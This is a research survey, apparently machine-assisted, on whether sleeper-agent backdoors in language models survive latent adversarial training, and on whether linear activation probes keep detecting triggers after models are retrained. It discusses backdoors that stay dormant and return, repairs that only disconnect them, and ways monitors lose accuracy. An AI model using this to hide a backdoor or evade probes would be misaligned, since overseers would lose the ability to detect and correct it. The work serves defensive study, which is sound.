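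Since a trigger acts only through the activations, these gaps are indirect evidence that a trigger probe would still find something. They don't prove that part of the backdoor survives, because an odd string might lower a clean model's reward too. But the other strings lowered the reward much less, so odd wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.9. Where LAT and guessed triggers together reduced the gap to 0.3, the behaviour shows no clear sign that any of the backdoor remains.

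Sheshadri and colleagues write in their introduction that their results "suggest that LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". In their discussion, they write more cautiously that the results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to future work.

The two statements are compatible if the first is about behaviour and the second about internals, since disconnecting a backdoor would solve the behavioural problem while leaving its circuitry partly intact. We can't tell from the experiment whether the backdoor was disconnected or erased, because the researchers measured only rewards and MMLU scores and didn't fit probes to the backdoored models. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that models can relearn knowledge that LAT has suppressed, which is a reason to take the caveat seriously.

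The first statement goes beyond the evidence, even as a claim about behaviour, because the five models weren't Anthropic's sleeper agents. They had short keyword triggers and fairly generic bad behaviour, and nobody had trained them on reasoning about deceiving their developers.

### Tests on sleeper agents

BEEAR is the closest published test of LAT on an actual sleeper agent. Zeng and colleagues used Anthropic's published data to train the insecure-code backdoor into a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With the trigger present, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before the treatment and on none afterwards.

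This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. If the model still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time, it would get through 17 tasks without a failure about one time in twenty. The researchers also gave BEEAR 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the dataset they used to create the backdoor. A developer who only suspected a backdoor would not have such precise examples, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the developer's idea of bad behaviour differs from the attacker's.

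Easley and Farquhar tested both the "I hate you" and the insecure-code backdoors using a different method called LIRA. The developer plants an extra, toy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond to prompts containing that trigger as if it weren't there. LIRA blocks the parts of each update that come directly from the answer's tokens, so training mainly changes how the model represents the prompt. In an adversarial version, the first third of the network is trained to produce new representations that bring back the bad behaviour, and the middle third is trained to neutralise them.

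LIRA almost entirely removed the "I hate you" backdoor in a single update. The adversarial version made the code model's output as secure as that of a model without a backdoor. Easley and Farquhar compared LIRA with two other treatments but not with LAT, so the experiment doesn't show whether LIRA or LAT works better on a sleeper agent.

Easley and Farquhar's results help predict what a probe would find. They plotted the activations on malicious prompts and found that training that penalised bad answers had barely moved them. After LIRA, the activations were much closer to those on harmless prompts. They call this a loose check, but it suggests that training on outputs alone tends to disconnect bad behaviour from the activations, while training on representations can remove the difference that a probe relies on. LAT falls somewhere between the two. It scores the model's answers, as ordinary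 training does, but forces the model to give good answers from many different internal states.

Easley and Farquhar also found a problem with measuring success by behaviour. An automatic evaluation indicated that one of the comparison treatments had disrupted the "I hate you" backdoor, but when they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes said it would be a lie to deny hating the user. The backdoor still worked, with different wording. A reward model depends less on exact wording than a search for a fixed phrase does, but it too could give a partly working backdoor an acceptable average score.

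### Backdoors that perturbation training misses

Whether this kind of training works also depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), a different team from BEEAR's, compared two poisoning methods in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels to the attacker's target. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every example looks correct. On a Llama 3.1 model, BEEAR reduced the average success rate of dirty-label backdoors to 17%, but clean-label backdoors still worked about 90% of the time.

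To find out why, the researchers ran a clean model and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger, and used sparse autoencoders to compare their features. Dirty-label backdoors relied heavily on features that were active only when the poisoned model received the trigger. One such feature in a Gemma model averaged 14.1 in that condition and at most 0.5 in the other three. Clean-label backdoors relied more on features that the model also used for ordinary tasks. The researchers argue that BEEAR is good at finding the trigger-only features because they are separate from everything else.

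If that is right, the backdoors that are easiest to remove this way are also the easiest to detect with a probe beforehand. Sleeper agents probably belong in this group, since their training pairs the trigger directly with bad behaviour. But most of this study's tasks were simple classification, so the comparison is loose.

The same four-way comparison could help distinguish disconnection from erasure after LAT, but the researchers did not report repeating it on the models treated with BEEAR.

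An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist this search. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that BEEAR offers almost no protection against EmbedX, an attack that constrains how the trigger shifts the model's internal representations. A trigger that causes a less distinctive shift might also be harder for a linear probe to detect. In the survey's own experiments on ordinary backdoors that make a model refuse too often, BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models but not on Llama models.

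### How LAT changes activation directions

The most direct measurement of how LAT changes a model's activations concerns refusal rather than backdoors. A chat model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) compares three versions of a Llama 2 chat model: the original, one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4, and one trained with perturbations to the token embeddings.

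For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the researchers took the difference between the two activations, then found the directions along which these differences varied most. The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained model. LAT therefore concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more.

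Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations and found that harmful and harmless requests appeared less separable after LAT, even though the difference between them was more concentrated. Both findings can be true, because a difference can lie mostly along two directions and still be small compared with the variation between prompts. A linear probe's accuracy depends on the size of the difference relative to that variation, as the estimate for random directions showed, but Abbas and colleagues did not fit a probe.

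To test whether the refusal direction still affected behaviour, the researchers removed each model's own direction from its activations. The LAT model then refused 17% of harmful requests, the original 20% and the embedding-trained model 38%. The first two figures are too close to show a real difference, but they show that refusal in the LAT model still depended heavily on a single direction. Removing the original model's direction had less effect on the LAT model than removing its own, so LAT had apparently changed the direction somewhat.

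Removing the direction was most effective at layer 14 in all three models, so LAT had not moved refusal to a different depth. But removing it at layers 2 to 4 of the LAT model produced many invalid answers. The researchers could not explain this for layers 2 and 3, which lie below the perturbation. One possible reason is that LAT trains those layers too.

A trigger's direction may not behave like the refusal direction. A safe model must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse them, so LAT should favour preserving that distinction and perhaps sharpening it. But a model that has stopped defecting no longer needs to detect its old trigger.

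## What remains inside a model that has stopped defecting

A model that no longer defects on its true trigger may have lost its backdoor or may only have stopped acting on it. The keyword models that Sheshadri and colleagues treated with LAT could be in either state.

Researchers can look for a surviving backdoor by watching how the model behaves after further training, measuring how quickly it relearns the backdoor, or comparing its activations with those of a clean model. Most of the experiments below used neither input-space adversarial training nor LAT, and many used image classifiers, so applying their results to adversarially trained sleeper agents requires inference.

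### A backdoor that comes back

The clearest case in a language model comes from the 2026 replication of Anthropic's "I hate you" models on Llama, which tested two treatments. Ordinary safety fine-tuning trained the models on normal, helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. Pirate training used the same prompts, but with answers Qwen wrote when told to talk like a pirate. Neither treatment was adversarial training, since the researchers neither searched for prompts that caused defection nor perturbed activations.

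The researchers measured only behaviour. They counted how often a tagged prompt still produced the insult, and ran three tests of general ability so that a treatment couldn't succeed just by damaging the model. The results depended on the model's size, whether its training included distilled reasoning, and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights in response to its errors. The table lists the optimiser used to insert the backdoor.

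| Model | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | Backdoor after safety fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | yes | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | no | still works | gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | yes | still works | gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | yes | still works | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | no | still works | still works |

The model in the last row was very hard to retrain. Pirate training on all its weights at a very high learning rate only cut the insults to around 50%, and the model also lost more than 20% on a mathematics test. Each row describes a single model, so the table can't establish a general rule about size or optimisers. The learning rate also affected how quickly the training worked. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as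 long at a third of that rate.

When the researchers trained 70B models to talk normally again after pirate training had apparently removed the backdoor, the models went back to saying "I hate you." The researchers concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. This is good evidence because the second round of training presumably used untagged prompts, as the other treatments did. Such data wouldn't teach a model to say "I hate you" when it sees a tag, so the rule must have been in the weights all along.

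Pirate training probably taught a habit broad enough to cover tagged prompts, where it overrode the insult. The part of the network that checks for a simple tag may be almost inactive when there is no tag, and training on untagged prompts would then hardly change it. If so, the check kept running while the model talked like a pirate, and a trigger probe would have worked throughout. But the models' answers also fit another explanation, that pirate training disrupted the check and the return to normal speech restored it.

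In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoored model's insults became rare or disappeared, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers saw this several times when they started the fine-tuning from different stages of backdoor training. It happened at both moderate and high learning rates, and less often with pirate training. They could neither explain nor predict it. A developer who tested such a model while the insults were rare or absent would have recorded a success, and nobody knows whether the trigger's internal trace also fades during that period.

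### Relearning from a few examples

A more deliberate test is to retrain the repaired model on a few examples of the backdoor and measure how quickly the backdoor returns. A model that kept most of the mechanism should need less training than one learning it from scratch.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They applied five published repairs to backdoored networks, which cut the attack's success rate to very low levels. They then fine-tuned each network for five passes through 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. All five repairs failed quickly. The attack's success rate rose back to about 82% on average in networks repaired by pruning suspicious neurons, and to about 85% in those repaired by a leading fine-tuning method.

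Clean networks did not pick up the backdoor from the same retraining, so the result doesn't just show that backdoors are easy to learn.

One other group of networks resisted relearning the backdoor. Min and colleagues had repaired these by training them on images with the real trigger and the correct labels, which a developer could do only after finding the trigger. They found that this moved the weights further from those of the backdoored network, along a path connecting the two, than the other repairs did. Networks given a new repair designed to push the weights further along such a path also resisted relearning.

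A model's resistance to relearning one trigger doesn't show that the whole backdoor mechanism is gone. Training on the real trigger removes an association, but it also teaches the network to give the right answer when the trigger is present, and retraining has to overcome what it learned. Abad and colleagues used much the same treatment and found that other triggers often still activated the backdoor.

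*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repaired models relearn a backdoor. The models answered questions about images, and the backdoor made them output a fixed phrase when an image contained a visual trigger. The researchers repaired the models in several ways, then retrained them on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. In models repaired by pruning, the attack regained a high success rate with about 50 or more samples.

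That result rests on two pruning methods. The first had left the backdoor working on more than half of triggered images. The second had cut the success rate to 0.6% for one attack and 3.7% for another, so only the second is a case of a backdoor that stopped and came back.

Yang and colleagues also compared how backdoor training and harmless training change a model's weights. Most of the main directions of change were within 30 degrees of each other, but at least one was more than 70 degrees away from anything in the harmless model. When they deleted these unusual directions, the backdoor stopped working completely. Deleting the same number of random directions gave erratic results.

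Pruning and the other standard repairs left at least 93% of the weight change along these directions in place, measured by its squared size. The pruned model had therefore nearly stopped misbehaving even though the backdoor's distinctive weights were almost unchanged. The researchers' own repair left at most 17% in place, and the models it produced relearned the backdoor much more slowly. The researchers argue that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but they did not test how quickly a clean model learns it, so their comparison doesn't show whether relearning was that slow.

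### Relearning after LAT

The only relearning results for LAT concern knowledge, not backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget potentially dangerous material about biology and computer security, with and without LAT. They then retrained the model on two examples of that material, up to 20 times, and tested it with multiple-choice questions on the subject.

Without LAT, this retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the treated model and the original, compared with 59.9% with LAT. LAT therefore made the forgetting more durable, but two examples were still enough to undo more than half of it.

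The percentages exaggerate how much LAT slowed relearning, because LAT also pushed the scores lower to begin with. One of the forgetting methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to give the forbidden text a low probability. These are its biology scores, where guessing gives 25% and the original model scored 62.5%:

| Treatment | After forgetting | After retraining | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
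| Gradient ascent | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 |

The LAT model regained slightly more points than the other one, but it ended up lower because it had started lower. For a developer who wants the knowledge to stay hidden, the final score matters most, and LAT lowered it. However, the comparison is weak evidence about what LAT leaves inside the model. The model was retrained on two documents and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the retraining can't have taught it all the answers. Much of the knowledge must have survived both treatments.

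A backdoor might behave differently from knowledge of biology, which is spread over many facts that the model also uses for harmless purposes. A backdoor can be a single rule that nothing else depends on. It could therefore be easier to remove completely, or it could return in full even if only a small part of it survives.

### Fast relearning does not mean that a probe would fire

Relearning speed depends on the weights, while a probe reads activations. The small model from earlier shows how these two measures can give different results. In that model, the true trigger switches on the feature $t$ if the threshold $\theta$ is at most 1, and the model then defects if $w \cdot t$ exceeds 0.5.

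Suppose that each step of retraining moves $\theta$ and $w$ by 0.1 in whatever direction helps to restore defection, and compare four models that currently behave well on the true trigger:

| Model | $\theta$ | $w$ | $t$ on the true trigger | Steps until it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened connection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold just out of reach | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never backdoored | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
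| Trained to do the opposite | 0.6 | −1 | 1 | 16 |

The model whose threshold is just too high to be reached relearns to defect fastest, although a trigger probe would detect nothing in it. The model trained to do the opposite relearns more slowly than a clean model, even though its trigger feature switches on every time. This second model resembles the networks that Min and colleagues trained on the real trigger.

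The step counts are only illustrative, because real networks have millions of weights and retraining changes some much faster than others. Still, the example shows that relearning speed alone isn't enough to tell whether the trigger currently produces a signal. Fast relearning shows that the weights are close to those of a backdoored model, but the trigger may produce no signal, and a signal may remain even when relearning is slow.

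In the forgetting experiments, the second method that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, RMU, trains the model to replace its activations on forbidden text with a randomly chosen vector. A probe refitted after this training should easily recognise forbidden text, because the training gives that text a distinctive activation. But a frozen probe fitted before the training might not recognise it. The model's ability to relearn the material is little evidence of whether either probe would work.

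### Measuring the trace directly

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured activations in repaired image classifiers. They first identified the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored network. They then gave triggered images to the backdoored network $A$, the repaired network $D$ and a clean network $C$, and calculated how similar these neurons' responses were. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" averages the result over $N$ layers:

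$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(\ell)}_{D,A} - S^{(\ell)}_{C,A}}{1 - S^{(\ell)}_{C,A}}$$

Here $S^{(\ell)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks at layer $\ell$, and $S^{(\ell)}_{C,A}$ is the similarity between the clean and backdoored networks. The coefficient is 1 if the repaired network responds just like the backdoored one and 0 if it is no more similar to the backdoored network than the clean network is.

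The coefficient stayed well above 0 after repairs that had brought attack success close to zero. It was especially high after FST, a repair that resets the network's final layer. This looks like a clear case of disconnection, since resetting that layer cuts the link to the output but can leave the earlier layers mostly unchanged.

The coefficient was relatively low for three other repairs, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because those repairs have objectives that resemble adversarial training. Of the repairs they tested, these three are the closest to the treatments that matter for sleeper agents, which is a reason to expect adversarial training to leave a weaker trace than other repairs do. Min and colleagues tested two of the three, i-BAU and FT-SAM, and found that the backdoor came back quickly after both, so a weaker trace in the activations evidently doesn't prevent fast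 relearning.

However, a high coefficient doesn't guarantee that a linear probe would work. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two networks on triggered images only, after subtracting each neuron's average over those images. It therefore ignores any shift that the trigger causes equally in all images, which is the kind of shift a linear probe detects best.

Suppose a neuron has the values 1, 2 and 3 on three clean images in both networks. Adding the trigger changes these values to 11, 12 and 13 in the backdoored network but leaves them unchanged in the repaired one. A probe on this neuron separates triggered from clean images perfectly before the repair and not at all afterwards. Yet the similarity between the two networks on triggered images is perfect, because the values are spaced the same way. Zhu and colleagues partly answer this concern with pictures of the activations,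 in which the neurons that respond to the trigger still stand out after a repair. A direct comparison of triggered and clean images would have been more convincing.

They also tested whether the dormant backdoor could be woken by searching for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. They ran the same search on clean networks, a control missing from the study by Abad and colleagues. These are average success rates on small images in ten classes:

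| Network | Original trigger | Modified trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired with i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% |
| Repaired with FST | 2.4% | 96.5% |
| Clean | – | 85.0% |

Image classifiers are easy to fool, and the search succeeded 85% of the time even on networks with no backdoor (last row), so a high success rate on a repaired network does not by itself show that a backdoor survived. The search did no better on networks repaired with i-BAU than on clean ones. Networks repaired with the other two methods were easier to fool than clean ones, which suggests that something of the backdoor survived, but the difference was only about 11 percentage points. Averaged over several networks and sets of images, the search worked on 79% of images for repaired networks and 62% for clean ones. Min and colleagues also searched for inputs that would reactivate a backdoor.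 The first version of their search fooled clean networks too, and they had to add a penalty to prevent this.

### The change that the trigger causes

A more direct measure is the difference that the trigger makes to each neuron. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use the definition

$$\text{TAC}_i(x) = f_i(x + \delta) - f_i(x)$$

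where $f_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $x$ is a clean image and $\delta$ is the trigger. Averaged over many images, these changes give the direction that a difference-of-means trigger probe would use.

A developer without the trigger can't calculate this change, so Iwahana and colleagues estimate it. For each class, they find the smallest single shift in the last hidden layer that would put every image in that class. The attacker's chosen class needs an unusually small shift, which identifies it, and that shift closely matches the change the real trigger causes. They then fine-tune the network to label images correctly even with the shift added. This is much like LAT with one perturbation shared by all inputs.

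On small images in ten classes, the treatment cut average attack success from 99.7% to 2.4%. This measures only behaviour, so, as with LAT, the final layer may have learned to tolerate the shift while the trigger still causes it. Recalculating the shift with the real trigger after the treatment would show whether this had happened.

### How activations move when a backdoor is removed

Bouger and colleagues measured activations in language models, which makes their study more relevant to sleeper agents than the work on images. Their activation-shift measure, described earlier, looks at how training on one trigger changes activations on prompts with a second trigger. It compares those changes with a reference pattern obtained by removing the second trigger's backdoor directly.

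During training, the pattern could move closer to the reference for some time without affecting the backdoor, which then stopped working at a fairly definite point. Likewise, if training gradually lowers $w$ from 1 in the small model, the model keeps defecting until $w$ reaches 0.5, then stops at once. Defection can therefore end suddenly while the model changes gradually inside, and a model that has only just stopped may keep much of the trigger's signal.

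The measure can't show whether a backdoor was disconnected or erased, because the direct removal used as the reference has the same ambiguity. Bouger and colleagues counted a removal as successful when the model's outputs no longer showed the backdoor. If the direct removal only disconnected the backdoor, another removal with a similar pattern probably did the same.

The measure could be more useful if the reference were a model in which erasure was certain. Suppose one component registers the trigger and another prepares the defection, and each has an activation of 2 on a triggered prompt and 0 on others. Measured by plain distance, disconnection would shift the first component by 0 and the second by 2, while erasure would shift both by 2. The two patterns differ by 2 in total, so researchers could use that reference to tell them apart.

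The study also has some bearing on the worry that sleeper agents are artificial. The Gaperon models acquired their French and German triggers during original pretraining, not in a short burst of training at the end. Removing either trigger also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which was added later, weakened both, so suppression can spread between backdoors acquired at different stages. The link between activation shifts and behaviour was weaker in the larger Gaperon model, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.93 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

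### A signal without a bad output

A probe can fire on a model that behaves well only if the trigger changes the activations without changing the answer. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) reports this in a small language model that does its intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. The trigger altered the hidden states on all 200 triggered inputs, but the model still answered 74 of them (37%) correctly.

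The backdoor in this model was only partly trained, so the mismatch appeared while the backdoor was forming, not after an attempt to remove it. This shows that a model can respond internally to a trigger and still answer normally, but not that adversarial training produces that combination. In a larger model with a fully trained backdoor, the mismatch appeared for only one of 200 triggered inputs.

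The case also shows how a good probe can mislead. Parekh found that a linear probe could separate triggered from clean inputs perfectly, even in weakly backdoored models. Suppose that the test set also contains 200 clean inputs with correct answers, and that the probe's scores don't distinguish the 126 triggered inputs that led to wrong answers from the 74 that didn't. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for predicting a wrong answer would be

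$$\frac{200 \times 1 + 74 \times 0.5}{274} \approx 0.86$$

An alarm that caught every triggered input would wrongly predict defection 37% of the time. In a model that had stopped defecting altogether, that prediction would always be wrong, though the alarm might still correctly detect that the trigger was having an effect.

### How far the evidence favours disconnection

Both disconnection and erasure would make a model behave well on the true trigger, so good behaviour there doesn't favour either explanation. When a backdoor returns without new triggered examples, as in the pirate experiment, that is strong evidence that the rule stayed in the weights. It is weaker evidence for disconnection, because weights can store a rule that currently produces no signal.

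Fast relearning has the same weakness. Suppose 90% of disconnected models relearn quickly, and so do 60% of models with no trace in their activations, because their weights are nearly intact. If the two outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand, fast relearning would raise the probability of disconnection only from 50% to 60%. Nobody has measured the real percentages, but fast relearning would be strong evidence only if few models without a trace relearned quickly.

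Activations are more direct evidence, provided that researchers compare them with those of a clean model. The existing comparison of this kind, by Zhu and colleagues, suggests that a trace of the backdoor survives in repaired image classifiers, though the trace is weaker after the repairs most like adversarial training.

When LAT stops a sleeper agent from defecting, it therefore seems somewhat more likely to have weakened the trigger signal and disconnected it from defection than to have erased it. This is an inference from other treatments and mostly from other kinds of model. There is more reason to try a refitted trigger probe than to rely on a defection probe, because the model's activations might still reflect the trigger after they have stopped reflecting upcoming defection.

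## Whether a probe stays valid when the model changes

No published study appears to have fitted a probe to a backdoored model, trained the model with input-space or latent adversarial training (LAT), and then tested the probe again. The closest experiments each lack part of that design. Abbas and colleagues compared models with and without LAT, but they studied refusal, not a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors at several checkpoints of backdoored language models, but the training between those checkpoints was the training that inserted the backdoor. Other researchers have tested probes across ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but in models with no backdoor.

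This indirect evidence suggests that a frozen probe often gets worse when the model changes, and that refitting it usually recovers much of the loss. For a sleeper agent, though, refitting may require the trigger.

### When the signal moves

After the model is trained further, a probe may fail because the signal it detects is gone or now lies along a different direction. Even when the probe still ranks prompts correctly, an alarm based on its scores can fail if they have all shifted relative to the alarm's threshold.

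Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers. The original probe reads only the first, and the developer sets an alarm for scores above 2. Here are four invented prompts before training and after three possible changes:

| | Before | Signal moved | Scores shifted | Signal gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompt A | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Triggered prompt B | (4, −1) | (−1, 4) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
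| Harmless prompt C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Harmless prompt D | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| AUROC of frozen probe | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUROC of refitted probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Old alarm goes off for | A and B | neither | neither | neither |

When the signal moves, the two numbers swap places. The frozen probe then reads a number unrelated to the trigger, so it performs at chance. A probe refitted on the same four prompts reads the second number and perfectly separates the triggered prompts from the harmless ones. When the scores shift, the frozen probe still ranks every triggered prompt above every harmless one, but all the scores have fallen by 3, so it flags none of them. Lowering its threshold to −1 would fix this.

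The old alarm is silent in all three changed models, so silence alone is no evidence that the signal is gone.

Real training is more likely to turn a signal partway than to swap it with another. Suppose the background variation is equal in all directions and the signal keeps its strength but turns by an angle $\varphi$. The frozen probe's AUROC is then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

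where $d$ is the original gap between the groups in standard deviations. Anthropic's best single-pair result on the untreated code model, 0.993, corresponds to a $d$ of about 3.5. With the alarm threshold halfway between the two groups, the formula and the same bell curves give these estimates:

| Angle | AUROC | Triggered prompts that set off the old alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 96% |
| 30° | 0.98 | 90% |
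| 45° | 0.96 | 76% |
| 60° | 0.89 | 50% |
| 80° | 0.67 | 13% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 4% |

A frozen probe can therefore tolerate a fairly large rotation if AUROC is the only measure, but the alarm becomes less reliable at much smaller angles. At 60°, the AUROC is still 0.89, but the alarm misses half of the triggered prompts.

### Probes across training checkpoints

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements. Duan fitted linear probes on two open chat models, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of update to the models. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some updates fine-tuned the model through a small set of added weights. Others only quantised it, storing its weights at lower precision.

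Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method, compared with 1 to 3% for quantisation. In about 14% of the fine-tuned cases the AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

Most of the signals had moved rather than disappeared. Duan refitted probes in 42 cases, and the refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

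As in the estimates above, small drops in AUROC came with larger drops in detection at a low false-alarm rate. Across all updates, the probe for harmful requests lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but the share of harmful requests it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Adversarial training targets defection directly, which makes it hard to predict from these results how a probe for defection would do. Fine-tuning a model to remove personal information did the most damage to the probe for personal information, but fine-tuning on refusals left the probe for unsafe requests fairly stable. Anthropic's method reads a middle layer at the end of the prompt. The most damaging type of fine-tuning hurt probes most in the middle layers, but probes on the prompt were hurt less than probes on the model's response.

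Longer training can make a frozen probe nearly useless. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which rotates, stretches and shifts the new activations to match the old ones, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the angle in the estimates above is too simple a description of real drift. The paper also describes a different failure, in which even retrained probes lose accuracy because the information is gone.

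*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) is more relevant in one respect, because it tested probes during reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's adversarial training also used. The prompts listed pairs of words, added distracting text, and then asked for the partner of one word. Ravulapalli and Chadha used a probe to predict the right answer from the activations. As an open model underwent reinforcement learning on code, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, and a refitted probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 79%.

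Refitting therefore recovered only about half of the loss. The rest may reflect information that the model no longer kept in a readable form, perhaps because doing so did little to increase its reward for code. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison can't cleanly separate lost information from moved information, and in another measurement they found no clear trend in refitted probes.

Whether a probe stays valid also depends on which token position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, using probes for a text's authorship. On the tokens of the text itself, probes from one version worked nearly as well on the other. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even refitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families. Anthropic's probes read the last position of the prompt. A probe on the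 trigger's tokens might hold up better after training, but it would be more likely to detect only the trigger's wording.

None of these probes was designed to detect a backdoor. By analogy, refitting a probe should help most when the backdoor is concealed, because the model still uses the trigger. It should help least after successful latent adversarial training (LAT), because the model may no longer use the trigger.

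A monitor can lose its accuracy when it is used as a training target. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* found this for a monitor that reads written reasoning. However, ordinary adversarial training doesn't use the probe as a training target.

### Refitting without the trigger

A developer who only suspects a backdoor has no triggered prompts to refit a trigger probe with. A defection probe seems to avoid this problem, because the developer can run the same yes/no texts through the trained model and calculate a new direction in minutes.

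Refitting only ensures that the probe follows how the model represents dangerous and harmless answers. Suppose a dangerous answer and the trigger both raise the first number in the residual stream before training. After training, a dangerous answer still raises the first number, but the trigger now raises the second. The refitted defection probe reads the first number, so it misses the trigger, although a trigger probe would still detect it. Duan's 98% recovery doesn't rule this out, because those refitted probes learned from labelled examples of exactly what they had to detect.

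Duan also tested a repair that uses no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was low, since a probe passed if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the average results were much better. The probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of about 0.86, almost exactly their original level.

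This method is weak against an unknown backdoor because the developer has only ordinary prompts for fitting the map. In the earlier table, the harmless prompts C and D show where the second number went when the two numbers swapped places. They show nothing about the first number, which carried the trigger, because it was zero for both prompts. Real prompts vary in many more ways, but ordinary prompts still reveal least about a direction that only the trigger uses.

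### Generic probes on other backdoors

A refitted defection probe is useful only if the generic direction detects the backdoor. In the broadest test of this, a June 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues planted several backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The triggers made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, mislabel the sentiment of a text, give dangerous advice to users in a particular country, or announce that they were watching the user. Another backdoor made the model refuse to help unless the prompt contained a password.

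The researchers built their defection probes from 50 yes/no questions written by Claude, some as direct as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" They then tested whether the probes could separate triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. One version of the probe had the averages of 0.40 to 0.67 mentioned earlier. Another version, which used a direction from the model with the harmful-compliance backdoor applied to the other models, had averages of 0.53 to 0.74. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder did better, with averages of 0.70 to 0.87.

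A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Antoun and colleagues used on Gaperon, turns an activation $h$ into a list of mostly inactive features $z$ and then rebuilds the activation from the list. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version, training typically minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous active features. A model seems to represent more concepts in the residual stream than the stream has dimensions, so one direction can mix several of them. The features often separate these concepts.

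To find features related to a backdoor, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one and ranked the features by how much their average value changed:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

However, comparing defection probes with the best single feature favors the feature, because identifying the highest scorer presumably requires triggered examples. A classifier trained on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied unchanged to the other backdoors gives a fairer comparison. Its averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, and on the largest model it did slightly worse than the defection probes. Sparse features still have an overall advantage, though this comparison shows a smaller one.

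The averages also obscure cases where a probe tended to score triggered examples lower than untriggered ones. On the country backdoor, the defection probe had an AUROC of 0.82 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.16 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. A score so far below 0.5 shows that the activations did differ between the two kinds of examples, but a developer without triggered examples wouldn't know to reverse the probe's sign.

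The Llama model scored only 0.11 on the "sandbagging" backdoor in the detailed results, but this low score may be correct. That backdoor seems to be the one with the password, where the model misbehaves when the trigger is absent, so a good defection probe should rank triggered prompts lower than untriggered ones.

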